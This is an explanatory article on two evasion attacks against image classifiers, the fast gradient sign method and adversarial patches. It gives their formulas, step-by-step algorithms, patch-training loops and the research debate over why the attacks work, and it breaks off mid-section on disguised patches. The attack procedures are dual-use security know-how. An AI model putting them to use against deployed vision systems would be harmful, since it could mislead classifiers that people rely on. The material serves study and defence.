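# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Adversarial Patches: How Two Attacks on Image Classifiers Work and How Their Impact Compares

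## What does it mean to attack an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". In the attacks covered here, the attacker changes the image but not the program, so that the classifier mislabels a picture that a person would still recognize correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as "evasion" attacks because they happen after training, unlike "poisoning" attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training itself.

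Two evasion attacks have become standard reference points. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM shifts every pixel of an image by a small amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead covered a small part of the image with a conspicuous pattern and left the rest unchanged. Both attacks depend on the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image.

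### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. With 8 bits per value, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, here called a grey level. Many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide and 224 high, so their input is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The classifier turns that list into one score per label. In the simplest case, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use as their starting point, the score of a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network passes the pixels through many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps between them, and also ends with one score per label. The softmax function then converts the scores s into probabilities p that add up to 1:

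pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Three labels with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how wrong this answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. Here it is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training changes a classifier's weights to lower its loss. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker also uses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. This input gradient has one number per pixel value, and the number's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases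 the loss. Simonyan and colleagues used a single backward pass per image to compute such gradients, of a label's score rather than of the loss, and find which pixels matter most to that label. The FGSM tutorial for the software library PyTorch describes the attack as a reversal of training, because it adjusts the input to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

The input gradient is accurate only for very small changes to the image. Close to the original image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum with the gradient as its weights, but this approximation can fail for larger changes.

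The loss is also an imperfect proxy for the attacker's real aim, which is a wrong label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with 1,000 labels. If it spreads its probability almost evenly, with the correct label barely ahead at about 0.001, the loss is high, about 6.9, but the classifier still picks the correct label. If the correct label instead gets just under a half and one wrong label gets just over a half, the classifier picks the wrong label even though the loss is only about 0.69. An attacker who simply maximises the loss would prefer the first outcome, in which the attack fails.

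### The standard test sets

Most of the figures for these attacks come from three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with ten labels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also with ten labels, including airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is far larger, and in attack papers the name nearly always means the subset used in an annual competition. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that this subset has 1,000 labels, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

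Each of those images has a single correct label, even if it shows several things. The organisers give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Answering "apple" would hardly be a mistake, so they allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the five highest-scored labels, and top-1 error is the share whose highest-scored label is wrong. In UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, teaching material that runs both attacks on ResNet-34, the network has a top-1 error of 19.10% on 5,000 unaltered ImageNet images but a top-5 error of only 4.30%.

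Classifiers' top-5 error fell quickly in the years when these attacks appeared. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The attacks therefore worked on systems that did very well on ordinary photographs.

### What the attacker chooses

Attacks differ first in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and describes a range of "grey-box" cases in between. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. The two settings are connected because an attacker can make an adversarial example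 using their own model and then try it on someone else's. If it also fools the second model, the attack is said to transfer.

The second choice is the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker picked in advance. The third choice is scope. The attacker must compute an image-specific attack anew for each image, but can compute a universal attack once and reuse it on many. The last choice is the point of entry. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines a digital attack as one in which the attacker can edit the numbers that the model receives. A physical attacker can only change what is in front of the camera.

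| Choice | FGSM, basic form | Adversarial patch, as published in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box to make; also tried on a model left out of the making |
| Goal | Untargeted | Targeted |
| Scope | Image-specific | Universal |
| Point of entry | Digital | Digital, or physical as a printed sticker |
| What changes | Every pixel value, by at most ε | One region, by any amount |

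These properties can be combined in other ways. FGSM can push an image towards a chosen label, as the UvA DLC Notebooks point out, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier universal perturbations that changed every pixel of the image. But in their usual forms the two attacks differ in goal, scope and what they may change, so a gap between their published success rates has at least three possible causes besides the classifier.

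### Two kinds of budget

If an attacker could change an image without limit, the problem would be trivial, since they could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a toaster. The limit on changes is called the perturbation budget, and the two attacks use different kinds of budget.

FGSM works under an L-infinity limit, which allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the limit by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one grey level, so they argue that a classifier should ignore such differences too. Researchers also use larger values of ε, which this argument does not cover.

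A patch has a limit on area. *CertMask* (2025), a paper on defending against patches, writes the attack as

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

where r is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, z is the attacker's pattern, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the original image disappears. Outside it nothing changes. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), another defence paper, states explicitly that the size of the change inside the region has no bound. Patch size, the share of the image area that the patch covers, is then the number to report: a square of 64 by 64 pixels on a 224-by-224 image covers about 8%.

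Neither scale is very useful for the other attack. A patch that turns some black pixels white has an ε of 255, and any possible pixel change is within that L-infinity limit. An FGSM perturbation, measured by area, covers 100% of the image even when people can't see it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the usual formula for adversarial attacks, which caps the size of the perturbation, does not account for patches, and they add a looser definition that includes them.

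### The units of ε

Even within one kind of budget, papers mix units. Some give ε in grey levels. Many divide pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1. Some networks expect values from −1 to 1. Others expect normalised inputs, from which the software has subtracted the average colour of ImageNet and which it has divided by the standard deviation of each colour channel (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green, 0.225 for blue). The same change then looks like this:

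| Grey levels out of 255 | 0-to-1 scale | −1-to-1 scale | Normalised input (blue channel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0157 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 | 0.279 |
| 32 | 0.1255 | 0.2510 | 0.558 |

UvA DLC Notebooks set ε to 0.02 on normalised inputs. Multiplying by the standard deviation, 0.225, and by 255 converts this to about 1.15 grey levels. Reading 0.02 as a value on the 0-to-1 scale would instead give 5.1 grey levels, more than four times the actual size of the attack.

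Goodfellow and colleagues use three scales in one paper. Their ε of 0.25 for MNIST is on the 0-to-1 scale and equals about 64 grey levels, which is plainly visible. Their 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to images after preprocessing that gives them a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their 0.007 for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, corresponds, they write, to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's software has converted it. That is one grey level, whereas 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale would be 1.8. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) reports an even wider spread among its target networks. The inputs of Inception v3 span a range of 2, and those of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 span a range of 255, so an ε of 1 would be half the range for Inception v3 but a single grey level for the other two.

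Later work has applied limits more uniformly. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attack, uses a limit of 4/255 for every ImageNet model, whatever its input size. This is possible because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. *RobustBench* acknowledges that differences in resolution and cropping still make attacks on different models "not fully comparable".

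### What counts as success

Success rates for the two attacks usually measure different things. For FGSM, researchers tend to report the error rate under attack, which is the share of attacked images that get any wrong label. That figure includes images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. ResNet-34 in the notebook has an error rate of 19.10% before any attack, so an attack that did nothing would still appear to succeed on 19.10% of the images.

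A patch is usually measured by its target rate, which is how often it makes the classifier output the target label. UvA DLC Notebooks count how often the patched image is classified as, for instance, "toaster", and leave out images that really show toasters. This is a much harder test than the error rate, since a patch that made the classifier wrong on every image, but never with the answer "toaster", would have an error rate of 100% and a target rate of zero. On images that do not show the target, every hit is also an error, so the error rate is at least as high as the target rate. The error rate alone does not show how often an attacker could have obtained a particular label.

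Another convention is to fix the success rate and report the size of the change needed to reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard measured FGSM this way in *DeepFool* (2015), finding the smallest ε that made a classifier wrong on 90% of the images.

### The discovery of 2013

Such weaknesses are older than deep networks. NIST traces evasion attacks to a 1988 paper and to 2004 studies of spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradients are an effective way to find inputs that fool a classifier. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed this for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial examples".

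Their attack was white-box, targeted and image-specific. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, such that the network gave x + r the label l and all pixel values stayed within the valid range. Nobody can in general solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises changes to the image, with weight c, and the second falls as the network gets closer to outputting the label l. A search tried different values of c, and for each one, a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS improved r over many rounds.

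The attack worked on every image tested. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, classified a whole set of altered photographs as "ostrich", at an average distortion of 0.0065. If that figure is a root mean square on the 0-to-1 scale, like the MNIST results, it equals about 1.7 grey levels. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Some of the altered images also fooled networks they weren't made for.

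The method was slow, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a 2015 laptop. It took more than 4 seconds for one MNIST image, compared with 20 milliseconds for FGSM on the same network, and more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 180 milliseconds. At those speeds, attacking all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about five weeks with the optimiser and three hours with FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues write that this slowness had made it impractical to train a network on its own adversarial examples, and they designed FGSM to need only one gradient per image.

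## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

FGSM replaces the optimiser's search with a single formula. For an image x with correct label y, and a classifier with weights θ and loss J, the attacked image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the input gradient, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero). Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as linear around the image.

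### Why the sign and not the gradient itself

Let η be the change to the image. The attacker wants the η that raises the loss most, while no entry of η is larger than ε in size. For a deep network this problem is NP-hard, as Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, so no known method solves it quickly in general. FGSM solves an easier problem. Close to x, the loss is approximately

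J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. The first term on the right is fixed, so only the sum matters. The L-infinity limit restricts each ηᵢ separately, which means that the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The solution is η = ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

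Each pixel value should move by the full ε, even if its gradient entry is small and it contributes little to the increase in loss. The limit applies to each value separately, so moving one less doesn't allow another to move more. Take three pixel values with gradient entries 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and let ε be 1. The sign step (1, −1, 1) raises the predicted loss by 0.62. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled to fit the same limit, is (1, −0.2, 0.04) and raises it by only 0.52.

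If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of η, the best step points exactly along the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. All pixel values then share one limit, so the best step changes the more sensitive ones more.

### The algorithm

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss for label y (the forward pass).
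2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixel values (the backward pass).
3. Replace each entry of the resulting gradient by its sign.
4. Multiply by ε.
5. Add the result to the image.
6. Clip the image to valid values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 255 becomes 255.

Clipping each pixel value to the valid range still gives the largest increase in the linearized loss that ε and the range allow, because each value contributes to that loss separately. However, a black pixel stays black if its gradient sign is negative, so images with large black or white areas change by less than ε on average.

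The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, which gives one gradient per image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines one-step methods by this single gradient computation. The attacker chooses only ε. FGSM doesn't check whether the resulting image fools the classifier, so Kurakin and colleagues call it a "candidate" adversarial image. An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the classifier's top prediction instead.

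### How small changes add up

Consider a linear score for a 224-by-224 colour image, whose 150,528 pixel values are on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. FGSM with an ε of one grey level moves each input by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, so all the contributions have the same sign and the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

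If a two-label classifier uses the logistic function to turn its score into a probability, shifting the score by 5.9 can raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%. The change to the picture that causes this shift would be too small to notice.

Now let a coin flip decide whether each input goes up or down by one grey level. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

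The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 388. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 388 grey levels to move the score as far as FGSM does with one, but an 8-bit image has only 256 levels. The ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalise this to n inputs with an average weight size of m. The attack then moves the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to n while ε stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this for neural networks, where engineers usually set the initial weights to a typical size of about 1/√n so that a layer's output doesn't grow with the number of its inputs. With 150,528 inputs, such a weight is about 0.0026, and one grey level moves the score by 1.5 instead of 5.9. FGSM is still 388 times as effective as noise, but its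 absolute effect grows with √n rather than n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for most common architectures before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, although strong regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) weakened and eventually removed it.

### From handwritten digits to the panda

For a linear classifier, the derivation involves no approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model computes a score w·x + b and picks a digit by the score's sign. The loss depends on the image only through that score, so the input gradient has the same signs as the weights for one digit and the opposite signs for the other. FGSM therefore adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. This shifts each score towards the wrong digit by ε times the sum of the absolute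 weights, which is the largest shift possible within the limit.

The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25, or 64 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justify such a visible change by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses GoogLeNet, a deep network, for which the formula is only approximate. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM changed the pixel values by one grey level, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two versions look identical to a person. This single photograph shows that a change this small can cause a misclassification, but not how often it does.

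### Targeted and iterative forms

To aim for a chosen label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The step changes direction:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

Kurakin and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing the target. One is to draw it at random. The other is to take the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the original image:

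y_LL = argmin_y p(y | x)

This least-likely-label form doesn't require the correct label, and its target is almost certainly wrong.

The iterative attack applies the same step many times with a smaller step size α, starting from x′₀ = x:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip_{x,ε}( x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′ₖ, y)) )

After each step, Clip_{x,ε} brings every pixel value back to within ε of the original image. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one grey level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for an ε of 8 and 20 for an ε of 16. The targeted version uses the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

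Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for this procedure. After each gradient step, the attacker projects the result, moving it to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity limit, this projection is the same as clipping. Each step requires a new gradient, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

The iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can adjust for the fact that the gradient may differ at the new position. If the score were perfectly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the iterative attack would push every pixel value the same way at each step and end exactly where FGSM ends. Any advantage of the iterative attack over FGSM at the same ε is therefore a sign that the network is not linear over that distance.

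### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. When such examples first appeared, researchers had suspected that the networks' extreme non-linearity caused them. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to each one.

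The argument that neural networks are nearly linear is based partly on how engineers build them. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Engineers chose such units because they make training easier. If the resulting network is nearly linear, an attack designed for linear models should work on it, and FGSM does.

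Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST supported the same conclusion. When they moved one digit along its FGSM direction, the label scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers covered wide ranges of ε instead of isolated pockets. They also compared the mistakes of different models on digits altered to fool a deep network. Where both models were wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular learned points, did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of digits altered by FGSM, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. They concluded that much of the error that different networks share reflects a common linear component.

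#### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Extra inputs increase both the shift that an attack produces and the score that it has to overturn. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so their ratio stays constant.

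They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which gave 51 times as many inputs. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If vulnerability had grown with √n, the large images would have needed only about a seventh as much change per pixel.

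This result seems to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but regularisation may explain the difference. Tanay and Griffin mention that their classifiers would have made fewer errors with less regularisation, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the effect of dimension disappear under strong regularisation.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To change the classification of an image, an attacker following the gradient has to turn the right half grey and then towards the opposite colour, at which point a person would classify it differently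 too. The problem is artificial, but it shows that linearity and thousands of inputs do not guarantee adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the angle of the boundary between two classes. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training forces the boundary to cut this sheet in the right place but hardly constrains the angle of the cut, because the data barely vary in the directions that lead off the sheet. A boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet can still separate the real images well, but a small change to any of them can then move it across the boundary. Tanay and Griffin work this out mathematically for linear classifiers. For deep networks the explanation is only intuitive, but it doesn't depend on how linear the network is.

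#### What the measurements show

The linear explanation also includes a factual claim about deep networks, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces that meet at kinks. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every kink on a straight line between two images. It found many kinks on lines from original images to their FGSM versions, usually more than on lines of random perturbation. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random kink density was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines had a kink density no higher than that of the random lines.

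Kinks would matter little if the slope were about the same on both sides. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250% and concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation was false.

They did refute its strict form, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. But FGSM only requires the loss to keep rising along one line, which it can do even if the gradient changes a great deal in other directions.

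Stronger evidence against the phrase "too linear" comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 4 grey levels. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under a 20-step iterative attack. If the loss were linear, the two accuracies would have been the same. They then trained the network further on attacked images, which raised its accuracy to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under the iterative attack. The network was now harder to fool and, judging by the smaller gap, more linear. Direct measurements of the loss confirmed that its curvature had fallen sharply.

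To test whether low curvature caused the resistance or was a side effect, they trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty that directly targeted curvature. Under the 20-step attack at an ε of 8, its accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for a normally trained network. They also found that the normally trained network's input gradient tends to point in the direction where the loss curves most. The alignment between the two directions averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions would give about 0.02. This fits the extra kinks that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted along FGSM lines.

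A linear prediction holds only over a very short range. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied seven trained image encoders, the part of a network that converts an image into a list of features. They measured how far an image could change before its features departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. Along random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. Along the most sensitive direction, the features of at least 90% of images passed the 10% threshold before 0.1 grey levels, and they then moved less than the linear prediction implied.

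If FGSM directions behave like those that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, even a step of one grey level, like the one in the panda picture, is several times larger than the range in which the linear formula is accurate. The calculation of the 5.9 shift still shows why aligned changes move the score more than random ones, but in that case it can't predict how far a real network's score will move.

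### What survives of the linear explanation

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved something close to the original claim for networks with random weights and inputs of length √n, where n is the number of values in each input. The output and the gradient then both have a roughly constant size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n, so a single gradient step of constant length is enough to flip the sign of the output. That step is about 1/√n of the input's length, or roughly 0.3% for an input with 150,528 values.

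Bubeck and colleagues say their theorems theoretically confirm Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. They also explain how a network can have many kinks and still be nearly linear. A ReLU network's gradient jumps from piece to piece at very small distances, but these jumps largely average out over the somewhat larger distances that matter for an attack.

Other researchers have extended this result. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on the network's width and required the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one step also works with a probability of at least 95% on convolutional networks, the kind traditionally used for images, when their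 weights are random. Their proof covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

All these theorems describe networks before training, and they limit the Euclidean length of the step rather than the change to each pixel value. The evidence that trained networks are nearly linear is narrower. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) found that label scores stayed close to a linear prediction all the way to the adversarial example, but it measured networks trained to resist attack. The paper accepts that the greater success of multi-step attacks on standard classifiers is evidence against full linearity.

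An inequality from Qin and colleagues helps to separate what was right in the original claim from what was wrong. For any change η within the limit,

|J(x + η) − J(x)| ≤ |Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ| + γ

where γ is the largest gap, anywhere within the limit, between the true loss and its linear prediction. An attack can raise the loss through a steep gradient, through non-linearity, or through both. FGSM chooses its step using the gradient term alone. For that term, Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic holds, since many small changes in the right directions do add up to a large one. But a network with a smaller γ is more linear and, for the same gradient, has a lower ceiling on the damage. Calling ordinary networks "too linear" therefore misdescribes what is wrong with them.

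This does not explain why training produces gradients that an attacker can exploit. One family of arguments starts from the geometric fact that, in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every point lies close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts. Montanari and Wu point out that this would explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them. They also discuss a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that an imperceptible change can alter. That proposal is compatible with approximate linearity.

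A more recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The stored concepts overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in synthetic settings that this interference is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and they present it as a complement to the older explanations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that it may even be the primary cause, while acknowledging that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, they tested only how making the network more robust affected superposition, so the claim that superposition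 causes vulnerability has still not been directly tested in a full-sized image classifier.

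## How is an adversarial patch made, and why does it work?

An adversarial patch is made with the same kind of gradient as FGSM, but the attacker uses it to optimise one pattern for many photographs. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would make a classifier label almost any scene "toaster", wherever it appeared in the picture. Because a gradient from a single photograph gives little information about other scenes, they optimised the average result over many photographs and placements.

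### Pasting the patch into a photograph

The masking formula from the first section changes only the pixels inside the mask, so the optimiser only has to adjust those. The attacker runs the same backward pass as for FGSM and keeps only the part of the gradient that falls on the patch. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels has 12,288 values to adjust.

Brown and colleagues write the pasting step as an operator, A(p, x, l, t), which rotates and rescales the patch p according to t, then pastes it into the photograph x at location l. The gradient can still be computed through the rotation and scaling, because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of pixels of the original. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) use the same fact in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to optimise the surface colours of three-dimensional objects.

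### The objective

The finished patch is the one that solves

p̂ = argmaxₚ E₍ₓ∼X, t∼T, l∼L₎ [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

- p is the patch, the only thing the attacker changes, and p̂ is the best one.
- X is a set of training photographs, and x is one of them.
- T is a distribution of rotations and sizes, and t is one draw from it.
- L is a distribution of positions in the image, and l is one of them.
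- ŷ is the target label, such as "toaster".
- Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives this label to the patched photograph.
- E is the average over all these random draws.

Training a patch to maximise the log-probability of the target label is the same as minimising that label's cross-entropy loss, which targeted FGSM also tries to lower. But patch training averages over many images, patch positions and transformations, while FGSM perturbs a single image using only that image's loss.

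*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) restates the objective without the logarithm, but the logarithm matters, especially early in training. If the classifier gives "toaster" a probability of 0.001 on some photograph, a small increase in the toaster score raises the log-probability by almost the same amount, but raises the probability by only about a thousandth of that amount. Without the logarithm, photographs on which the patch fails completely would hardly influence the optimiser.

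Averaging over random rotations, sizes and positions is a form of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced because ordinary adversarial images often stop working when the viewpoint changes. They drew new random transformations at every optimisation step. For flat images, they rescaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, moved it, changed its brightness and added noise. They made 1,000 adversarial images this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time.

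Each of those images was still a slightly altered version of one original. Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement to stay close to an original and averaged over photographs as well as transformations. They needed both averages because a pattern that works on many photographs doesn't necessarily survive rotation or scaling, as Athalye and colleagues saw in preliminary experiments with universal perturbations.

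The method does not guarantee that the attack will work from views outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

### The training loop

1. Fill the patch with random pixel values.
2. Draw a batch of photographs and, for each one, a random position, size and rotation.
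3. Paste the patch into each photograph.
4. Run the batch through the classifier and compute the average loss for the target label.
5. Backpropagate the loss to the patch's pixels, leaving the photographs and the classifier's weights unchanged.
6. Move the patch's pixel values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
7. Clip any value that has left the valid range.
8. Return to step 2 until the classifier gives the target label on nearly every draw.

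Brown and colleagues used gradient descent for step 6. Others use the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) runs PGD with the valid pixel range as the only limit, so the method is an iterative attack with the largest possible ε, applied to a few pixels.

Because the pixels in a patch can take any value, one step is not enough. A single FGSM step across the full range would turn every value in the patch fully dark or fully bright, based on a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) moved each value by two grey levels per step, so a pixel needs at least 128 steps to go from black to white. They ran 10,000 steps per attack on single images, but successful attacks needed an average of only 342 steps on ResNet-18 and 455 on ResNet-50.

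A universal patch takes more computation because each step processes a batch. If a patch takes 2,000 steps with 32 photographs each, the attacker computes 64,000 image gradients, as many as FGSM needs for 64,000 images. After that, the attacker can paste the patch into another photograph without computing a gradient, having access to the model, or knowing anything about the photograph. Brown and colleagues warn that one person could make a patch and share it online for others to print.

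The patch still depends on the photographs used to make it. *IPG* (2025), which makes patches to train defended models, describes both this dependence and the loss's slow convergence as weaknesses of the usual procedure. *IPG* instead draws a random subset of the whole image collection at each step, so that the patch doesn't adapt to particular batches.

### Several models at once, and a disguise

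Brown and colleagues also trained a single patch on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In effect, the objective then averages over models too. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through all five, which takes roughly five times as much computation as one network of average size. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one network gains little on the other four, so training pushes the patch towards weaknesses that the networks share. For the black-box version, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth.

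To make the patch less conspicuous, they added a constraint that keeps it close to a chosen picture:

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

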